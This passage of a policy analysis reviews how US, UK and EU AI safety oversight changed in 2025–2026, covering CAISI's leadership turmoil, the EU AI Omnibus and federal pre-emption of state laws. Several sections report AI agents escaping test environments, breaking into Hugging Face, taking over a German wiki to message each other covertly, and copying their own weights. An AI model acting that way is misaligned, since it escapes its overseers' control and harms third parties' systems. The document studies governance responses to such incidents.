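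Without the terms, outsiders cannot tell what the renegotiation changed, including whether OpenAI and Anthropic now give the government more or less access than in 2024. The administration's priorities might have led to more tests for biological weapons, or only to the removal of references to fairness. Khanna cites reports that CAISI later took down documentation about its agreements with companies, and he asked Lutnick to explain why.

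The agreements remain voluntary, so the companies that signed can presumably stop cooperating. But a developer that takes part can learn about a dangerous weakness from government experts before criminals find it, and may earn goodwill in Washington. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

### Two directors and no reports

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a respected scientist who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, to head CAISI, but dropped him within days in favour of Chris Fall. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported the department's account that it had decided on someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining, and had thanked him for his willingness to serve. Khanna writes, more harshly, that Burns was "ousted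 just four days into his tenure." The two accounts may describe the same events, since a new director can still be completing paperwork in his first week.

MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. There is a reasonable argument for caution, because the director oversees tests of his former employer's models, but the department could have kept Burns away from those tests. Few people who have never worked for a company that makes frontier models know enough about them to lead this work, so the centre will struggle to find a qualified head if past employment at an unpopular company disqualifies candidates.

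Fall held the post for three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation to Axios on 20 July 2026 but did not explain it. Khanna also wrote in his letter that Fall had resigned, but one of his questions refers to public reports that the White House had ousted Fall as well. Arvind Raman became acting head while remaining director of NIST, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

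At about the same time, CAISI stopped publishing its reports on models. Officials had reportedly told it to pause them while agencies set up the cyber framework under the June 2026 order. By August, members of Congress were asking why. Khanna complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship. The administration had asked for those findings in its Action Plan, so it appears to have abandoned part of its own programme as well as part of Biden's.

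Officials had some reason to be careful about publishing the results. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help attackers, and the government can use a finding without publishing it. But the joint reports of 2024 had shown that testers could publish useful conclusions and leave out dangerous details. Publication also matters more for CAISI than it would for a regulator, because CAISI cannot block a release or fine a developer. A critical public report is the strongest pressure it can put on a company.

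The most serious accusation concerns political control. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions, so the claim needs confirmation. Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others argue that contact with the president's staff could give a small, neglected body more influence and perhaps more money. They could be right about the influence, but findings shared only with the White House would not help a company's customers or a foreign government decide whether to trust a model.

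Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, described a different problem to the Associated Press. The government is also encouraging companies to build their own evaluation teams and hire outside auditors, as the White House accord of September 2026 requires, and Koepke wondered what role that leaves for government testers. In principle, government testers are more independent. Companies choose their auditors, can limit what they see and can stop using them, while government scientists don't depend on a developer for their fees. That advantage disappears if the government keeps the results to itself or removes directors for political reasons.

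### A new name for the consortium and a third one for the centre

In May 2026, NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of the consortium, which became the NIST AI Consortium. FedScoop noted that the group would keep some of its earlier work but change its scope. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists the new priorities as measurement, innovation, adoption, the use of AI in science and the promotion of American technology. Existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*.

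A safety researcher could still contribute to such a group, since measuring a model's abilities is part of making it safe. But an organisation that joined to study how to prevent harm had now agreed to take part in a programme that also promotes the technology.

After Trump's order on the term "super intelligence," the centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The consortium also changed its name again, to the NIST SI Consortium.

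Under this name, the centre produced its clearest work on loss of control. On 16 October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, NIST published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The centre developed them with the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the central term, "control incident," means an event in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and those actions break the operator's rules or escape human oversight. An event doesn't count if an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving, because the agent is then following someone's instructions.

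That distinction separates loss of control from ordinary hacking, in which someone attacks a computer system. A control incident starts with the AI system itself, for example when an agent makes payments that nobody approved. The AI system may then attack other systems. The agencies also defined a "near-miss" as an event that could easily have become an incident. Aviation authorities study similar events, such as planes that almost collide.

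The practices are fairly strict, though they are voluntary and companies face no penalty for ignoring them. Under them, developers should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in security settings. They should watch especially for agents that copy their own weights or run themselves where nobody is monitoring them. They should also assess the risks before a training run, and start or resume it only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied with the assessment. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that developers should confirm they have contained an agent before it resumes work, and should notify the government. Incident reporting was one of the scientists' main requests.

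The guidance also shows that the Associated Press overstated the change when it reported three weeks later that the centre had "stopped publishing its research." The centre stopped publishing reports on how particular models performed, so it no longer tells the public which company's agent is dangerous. It can still give companies general advice on managing dangerous agents.

### Did only the label change?

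The table compares the two bodies at the baseline and in late 2026.

| Measure | UK, January 2025 | UK, late 2026 | US, January 2025 | US, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | Misuse, loss of control, effects on society including bias | Misuse, loss of control, crime; bias dropped | Risks from models, labelling of synthetic content | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, control incidents, foreign models, opposition to foreign regulation |
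| Own statute | No | No | No | No |
| Budget | £100 million of start-up money from 2023 | Roughly $80 million a year | About $10 million a year | About $10 million a year |
| Staff and leadership | Technical team with a permanent chair | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Permanent director | Acting director; departures reported, no total available |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, two developers | Voluntary, five developers |
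| Published evaluations of models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Paused |

In Britain, the evidence mostly supports the government's claim that the work would stay the same. The institute kept its main subjects and did more work on loss of control than before. Dropping the promised tests for bias is a real loss for people whom biased systems treat unfairly, but it makes little difference to extreme risk.

The American case is harder to judge because the centre seems stronger when measured by its access but nearly closed when measured by its publications. Its remit narrowed in 2025 and then widened again. Loss of control disappeared from Lutnick's list in June 2025, came back as a research subject in July and had its own guidance by October 2026. The centre's loss of independence has lasted longer. It published joint safety tests in 2024, but two years later it could not keep a director for more than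 three months or release its own findings on models.

The American centre has $10 million to test models from five developers, the same amount it once had for two, and the models have become harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Testers used to check whether it had booked the right one. Now they also have to check every step the agent took, because it may have made a serious mistake on the way to the right answer. This decline in what the budget pays for is drift, and it would become a rollback if Congress or the administration refused a request for more money.

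On 25 June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to close, and authorised funding would give it a claim on future budgets, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The centre's independence would depend on whether the law protected the director from dismissal and required the centre to publish its results, the two protections that would have helped most in 2026.

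## The EU's simplification of its AI rules

The AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months. Those rules mainly protect people from unfair or faulty decisions by AI, for instance when they apply for a job. The Omnibus did not delay the Act's duties on extreme risk, which come closest to what the scientists had asked for. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to force a company to give it access to a model, a power that the British and American testing bodies lack.

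### Two sets of rules in one law

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained program, such as the one behind a chatbot. A system is a product that someone builds with a model, such as software that ranks job applicants.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. Annex I covers AI used as a safety component in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. Companies that provide these systems must manage the risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council of the EU identify the dangers as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, weak protection against attackers and a lack of transparency.

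The general-purpose AI duties apply to the models themselves. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, uses computing power to decide which ones count. A model falls under the basic duties if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must then write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 operations, one-tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and stricter duties apply. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists, so the stricter duties can cover a dangerous model that needs little computing power.

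Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets the stricter duties, which cover evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and security. Providers must use state-of-the-art evaluation methods, including documented red-teaming, and consider risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. They must report serious incidents without undue delay. The security duty covers the physical infrastructure as well as the model, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from these duties.

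Article 55 at least partly meets the scientists' requests for mandatory risk assessment, incident reporting and security. The rules for high-risk systems barely cover extreme risks, because they apply to a list of uses that does not include helping someone grow a pathogen. They overlap slightly with extreme risks on critical infrastructure, since the list includes AI that helps keep power or water supplies safe.

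### Early pressure and the liability proposal

Pressure to simplify the Act began almost as soon as it became law. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the Commission a report on European competitiveness. He argued that heavy and inconsistent regulation was holding back European technology companies. One of his examples was the extra duties for models above the Act's computing threshold, which legislators later left unchanged.

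The Commission began with a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which it had put forward in 2022. On 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit, it announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement among legislators. It completed the withdrawal that October. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm, which a victim can find almost impossible to prove without seeing how the system works.

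The directive, like the British frontier AI bill, had never become law, so its withdrawal was not a rollback. In 2024 the EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product from 9 December 2026. It will help people injured by a defective AI system, but not people unfairly rejected by a hiring program.

### The code of practice

Article 55 leaves a lot open, including how a company should assess a risk and how quickly it must report an incident. The EU filled in the details with a code of practice, which independent experts wrote after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups. Bengio, who led the Science paper, helped to write the code as chair of the working group on technical risk mitigation. The link between scientists' advice and government action was much harder to show for the earlier measures of 2023 and 2024.

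Large developers complained that drafts of the code demanded more than the Act did, particularly on testing by outsiders. Civil society groups and several members of the European Parliament complained that the drafts demanded too little. In the third draft, of March 2025, the experts had moved risks such as large-scale discrimination to a list that companies could consider at their own discretion. The experts missed their deadline of 2 May and published the final code on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties took effect.

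The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. The first three closely match the scientists' main concerns.

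A signatory writes a safety framework that sets out levels of risk and what the company will do when a model reaches them. This resembles the if-then commitments companies made in Seoul, except that a regulator now reads the framework. By the time the company releases a model in the EU, it must normally also give the AI Office a report on the model, explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Independent outside testers should take part in the evaluation, with some exceptions, such as when the company can't find anyone qualified.

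The report on each model is the closest thing to a safety case in any of these jurisdictions. But the company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and can release the model without waiting for approval, whereas Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to set the acceptable level. They also wanted models protected against hostile governments, but signatories need only protect them against insiders and non-state attackers.

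The code requires a company to send a first report within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems. The deadline is ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still meet the underlying duties and show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

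### From a call for a pause to a new law

In early July 2025, a week before the code came out, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act's general-purpose AI duties and high-risk system rules for two years. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, ruled out a pause. In September Draghi proposed pausing only the high-risk rules.

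On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed much the same thing. The start of the high-risk rules would depend on when technical standards and the arrangements for checking compliance were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for the listed uses, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. So the companies got roughly half of what they had asked for. The Commission proposed no delay to the duties for general-purpose models, which had taken effect in August.

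Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. Both Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, preferred fixed dates to the Commission's conditional ones. They also wanted to ban AI systems that make sexual deepfakes, a ban the Commission had not proposed. After the two reached a deal, Parliament approved the final text on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. The original high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August if the negotiations had lasted another week or two.

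| Measure | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for listed high-risk uses | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027, 16 months later | Not in force; would have applied for four months |
| Rules for AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028, 12 months later | Not in force under either timetable |
| AI literacy of staff | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it | In force but weaker |
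| AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | Machinery law must contain equivalent rules by August 2028 | Equivalent rules still to come |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026, four months later | In force |
| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | No explicit ban on the AI systems | Banned from 2 December 2026 | In force |
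| Duties for general-purpose models | From August 2025 | The same | In force |

The AI Office also gained wider supervision over AI systems.

### A weaker duty, a transfer and two bans

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the new law, gives the 16- and 12-month delays correctly but claims that "nothing already in force was rolled back." The AI literacy duty is an exception. Since 2 February 2025, it had required companies to make sure, as far as they could, that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. Companies now only have to support their staff's learning, and the Omnibus states that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. Legislators argued that one strict duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened small ones most. That argument is fair for a bakery with a chatbot but weaker for a hospital that relies on AI to read scans. The Commission had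 wanted to go further and replace the duty with encouragement from governments, but the final text still places a duty on companies.

The change for machinery is a case of what Bauer, Jordan and colleagues call arena shifting. The AI Act's high-risk requirements would have applied directly to, for example, an AI system that a factory robot uses to detect a worker's hand and stop in time. Now the Commission has to write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation. The official reason, quoted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, is that the two laws might overlap. The Omnibus requires a consistent level of protection and sets the same date for machines as for other products, August 2028. Whether workers lose any protection depends on rules the Commission has yet to write.

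Legislators also narrowed the high-risk category slightly. AI that only improves a product's convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Companies that decide their own listed system is not high-risk must still register it in a public EU database, but they can provide less information than before.

The bans on sexual deepfakes made the law stricter. They cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if it builds a system for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable result and it has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. A user breaks it only by deliberately making the images. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated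 nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The subject had become urgent in January 2026, when the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over images made with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The bans protect people from a serious and common harm, but they do not replace the postponed rules, which deal with different harms.

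The AI Office could already supervise a system if the same company had built both the system and the model behind it. It can now also do so when the system and model come from different companies in the same group, and it can supervise AI that forms part of very large online platforms or search engines, probably including Grok on X. The Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and order it to give access to its systems. If the company refuses, daily penalties can reach 5% of its average daily turnover. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, banking and the courts. Having one regulator for chatbots and the models behind them should make it harder for a company to blame one when officials ask about the other. But the leading American developers do most of their work outside the EU, where the Office's inspectors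 cannot go.

### Late standards and lost protection

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Standards turn a general requirement, such as adequate accuracy, into tests that an engineer can run. A company that follows an official EU standard is also legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies were originally due to deliver the standards by April 2025 but missed that deadline. Without them, a small manufacturer might have paid for one set of checks in 2026 and had to repeat them under different criteria a year later.

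The late standards are a real difficulty, but they do not fully justify the delay. The Act's requirements can apply without standards, as the duties for general-purpose models did in 2025, when companies had a code that was three weeks old. The Omnibus also cites the late arrival of common specifications and guidance, which the Commission could have supplied itself, and of national authorities, which member states should have set up. The EU's institutions and governments therefore justified the delay partly by their own lateness. Late standards also explain only the new dates, not the weaker literacy duty or the narrower definition of a safety component, which were meant to reduce the burden on companies.

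The rules were postponed because the standards were late, and the conditional timetable in the Commission's proposal suited that reason better than the final fixed dates do. Companies will now have until December even if the standards are ready by early 2027, and if the standards are late again, companies will have the same argument for another postponement. Fixed dates do make planning easier for everyone, including the regulators.

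In November 2025 more than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions, including the network European Digital Rights, called the Commission's plans the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. They were objecting to a wider package that also included changes to data protection law. Their description is too strong for the AI Omnibus alone, since the high-risk rules are still law and most of their content has survived.

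The groups' case about the people affected is stronger than the figure of 16 months suggests, because the AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless the provider significantly changes their design. By moving the start date, legislators extended that exemption to systems that companies launch in the meantime. A firm that first sells a program for ranking job applicants in October 2026 may keep selling the same design after December 2027 without meeting the requirements. Under the old timetable, it would have had to meet them from the first sale. The Omnibus confirms that one unit sold before the deadline exempts later units of the same type.

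The damage is limited because companies update AI products often, and a big enough update ends the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must also comply by August 2030 in any case. Applicants can still rely on the EU's laws on discrimination and data protection, although these laws do not require the provider to test its software for bias before selling it.

The delay for listed uses is therefore a clear rollback and has already deprived people of protection they would have had since August 2026. The delay for regulated products is also a rollback, but it deprives nobody of protection until August 2027. Neither delay has much effect on extreme risk.

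### What stayed in force for powerful models

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the Omnibus does not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. The one direct change to that chapter of the Act is that the Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, which could have given the code general validity across the EU. The Commission must still assess whether the code is adequate and publish the result. Companies that signed the code have the same obligations as before.

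Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, points out that companies had to comply with the duties from August 2025 but that the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines until August 2026. Legislators had planned this gap from the beginning, so it was not a concession. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

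The Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with €20 billion in annual sales could be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $10,000 under Biden's order.

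In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or make its provider withdraw or recall it, as Regnier reminded reporters on 11 September 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers the Commission's public mention of a recall in connection with specific incidents to be new. The Commission's powers partly meet the scientists' request that governments be ready to halt deployment. A recall would be of limited use if anyone had been able to download the model's weights.

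### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission prepared for its new role in the summer. On 20 July it adopted rules for evaluating models, including how officials would get access to them, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026). It also appointed Professor Abate, who specialises in the safety and control of AI systems, as lead scientific adviser, according to its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The AI Office opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

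The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which seems less likely because it was a Saturday.

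According to Mondaq, companies received two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, and it concerned copyright. The other went to an undisclosed number of leading developers and covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. News reports often cite the figure of more than 30 companies, which overstates how much safety enforcement there has been, because only the second set bears on extreme risk.

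Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in November that all the leading companies had replied and that officials were studying the answers. She described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not specify who must do it. The requirement to use outside experts comes from the code, so a company that has not signed it could dispute her reading.

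The escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026 were the first real test of the duty to report incidents. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had sent reports. No American law had required them to send such reports to the federal government. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes one report, about OpenAI agents that took over a disused German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to each other. The Commission would not say when OpenAI reported this, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met the requirement to report without undue delay.

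Virkkunen also admitted that the reports did not give her a complete picture. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and she thought companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. On 6 November officials sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models caused them, which took place in Europe and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. They also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

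A duty to report incidents is much less useful when the company has not noticed them. The duty still gave officials a legal basis for asking about incidents, and a company that gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

The AI Office's capacity is a more lasting worry. A study by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Under the Omnibus, the Office will get "adequate resources", but the normal budget process will determine the amount. Pour Demain also joined other groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, in an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the rules fully. The letter's most practical argument, as Uuk summarises it, is that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs people who can check claims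 about computing power and test results.

### Does the law cover a model that is still in testing?

Because the Act excludes models still in research or development, some lawyers argue that it did not apply to the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the rules do not cover the testing itself but do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

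The official's reading would let the Commission act after an escape like the one at Hugging Face, but it would not require a developer to take precautions before first testing an unreleased model. The scientists wanted such precautions when they asked for oversight from the start of development. Article 55 gives the Commission some support for a broader reading, because it requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development. However, that duty applies only to general-purpose models, and the Act's definition of these excludes models still in research. The companies could take the question to court.

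Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, or perhaps in January, according to people familiar with the matter. These people said officials could treat the agent escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

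## US state laws and the federal attempt to override them

After Trump ended the federal reporting duties in January 2025, state legislators partly replaced them with state laws. California's law on frontier models took effect on 1 January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. Since May 2025, the Trump administration and Republicans in Congress have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. None of these attempts had produced a statute by December 2026, though the White House helped stop a bill on frontier models in Utah.

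### How federal law overrides state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. Congress can expressly bar states by statute from regulating a subject, and courts can also infer pre-emption, for instance when a company cannot obey both laws. Congress can set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more than federal law does, or a floor, which lets them demand more but not less. It can also forbid state rules without creating federal ones, which leaves companies with no duties on the subject.

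Biden's 2023 order had left state legislators free to act. Once it was revoked, companies and officials who wanted fewer binding rules had little left to oppose at the federal level, and they turned to the states. Overriding the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would remove the nearest American substitute for the reports that Trump had ended, though it would not undo anything in the baseline, because those laws did not exist in January 2025.

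### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans made the first attempt to override state AI laws in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that carried much of Trump's programme. Section 43201(c) would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems, including laws passed later (quoted in Hung, 2026). The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025 (Sullivan, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*, 2025). The exceptions, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) calls narrow, were for measures that promote innovation, generally applicable laws and criminal provisions. The bill would not have replaced the state laws with federal duties for developers.

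Senators can pass a budget bill by simple majority, but the Byrd Rule bars provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate's commerce committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a funding condition. States would have to observe a "temporary pause" to qualify for additional funds from BEAD, a federal broadband programme. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, adds that the final drafts applied this condition only to states that accepted part of a new $500 million.

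Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes opposition to the moratorium from legislators in all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried about its effect on state laws on child safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed during an all-night session. Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell and others in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

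The margin overstates how much senators disliked pre-emption. Cruz must have been among the 99, and once the compromise had failed, senators who liked the idea had little reason to vote for a measure that was going to lose. The vote shows that a long ban with no federal rules attached could not pass, but it is much weaker evidence about a bill that includes federal rules. Blackburn herself introduced a bill for a single national framework that December, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*.

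### The order of December 2025

In the autumn, supporters of pre-emption tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked in November. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suspected that the White House leaked it to pressure Congress over the defence bill. If so, the tactic failed. McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) recounts that lawmakers left pre-emption out of the bill and the administration acted without Congress.

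Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. An executive order instructs federal officials, so it cannot cancel a state statute, and a company that stopped obeying California law because of this one would have had no defence in court. But a president can tell officials to sue states, withhold grants or write regulations, and the text, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uses all these methods:

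- The attorney general sets up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws, and states on the list lose part of their broadband money as far as federal law allows. Other agencies consider similar conditions for their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a federal reporting standard for AI models that would pre-empt conflicting state laws.
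- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, explains when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs."
- Two White House advisers draft a law for Congress that pre-empts state AI laws but spares those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

Bullock, of the think tank LawAI, finds most of these methods legally weak. The task force could argue that a state law burdens trade between states too heavily, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court held that such laws are generally valid unless they deliberately favour local businesses. The AI laws in dispute treat Californian and Texan companies alike. *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) allows challenges when the burden is clearly excessive compared with the local benefit. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has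 argued that laws such as New York's will do little for safety. Bullock answers that this is a policy judgment, which courts normally leave to legislatures.

The FCC has a more basic problem, because it regulates telecommunications services and an AI model is not one. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a committed supporter of pre-emption, who calls the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility." LawAI might be expected to doubt the order because it takes the risks of AI seriously, but Gibson Dunn (2025), a law firm that advises large companies, also thought the order unlikely to support broad pre-emption and told businesses to keep complying with state laws.

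The threat to states' funding is stronger. Congress allotted $42.45 billion to the broadband programme, and Bullock estimates that over $21 billion of it is not needed for building networks. States could argue that Congress distributed this money by formula and never authorised officials to withhold it over AI policy. A federal court in Rhode Island accepted similar arguments in November 2025, in a case where the Transportation Department had made grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. But the broadband statute makes the agency's decisions unusually hard to overturn. Even if a state won, the case might take several years, so a poor rural state may prefer to drop its AI bill.

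The leaked draft attacked California's frontier law by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion." The signed version dropped both passages and criticises only Colorado's law. Bullock took this as a small sign that frontier laws might be spared, but still thought officials would probably target them.

### Colorado's retreat and Utah's lost bill

Colorado's 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care that AI used in decisions about jobs, loans or education did not discriminate unlawfully. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, and on 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side. According to Proskauer (2026), this was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's order.

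The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it would require companies to prevent unintended differences between groups while leaving them free to discriminate in favour of diversity. It did not rely on pre-emption. The equal protection argument would not work against a law about biological weapons or loss of control.

Three days later a federal magistrate judge stopped the state from enforcing the law. The judge was granting a joint motion, according to the legal news site LawFuel, so both sides had agreed to the pause and the court had not decided who was right. Colorado's legislature then replaced the law, by 57 votes to 6 in one chamber and 34 to 1 in the other, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May. The lawsuit probably hurried them, but Polis had long criticised the old law and had even supported federal pre-emption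 to get rid of it. The replacement relies on notices, documentation and consumer rights. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

This is a rollback, since Colorado had adopted the stronger law before January 2025, but it has little bearing on extreme risk. Utah's HB 286 attracted far less attention but would have mattered more. It covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued. On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable."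 The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The bill's failure fits Bullock's expectation that federal pressure would work best on Republican states, which have more to lose from a quarrel with the White House. But the letter had no legal force, and the bill may have failed for other reasons. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by more than two to one and plans to bring the bill back.

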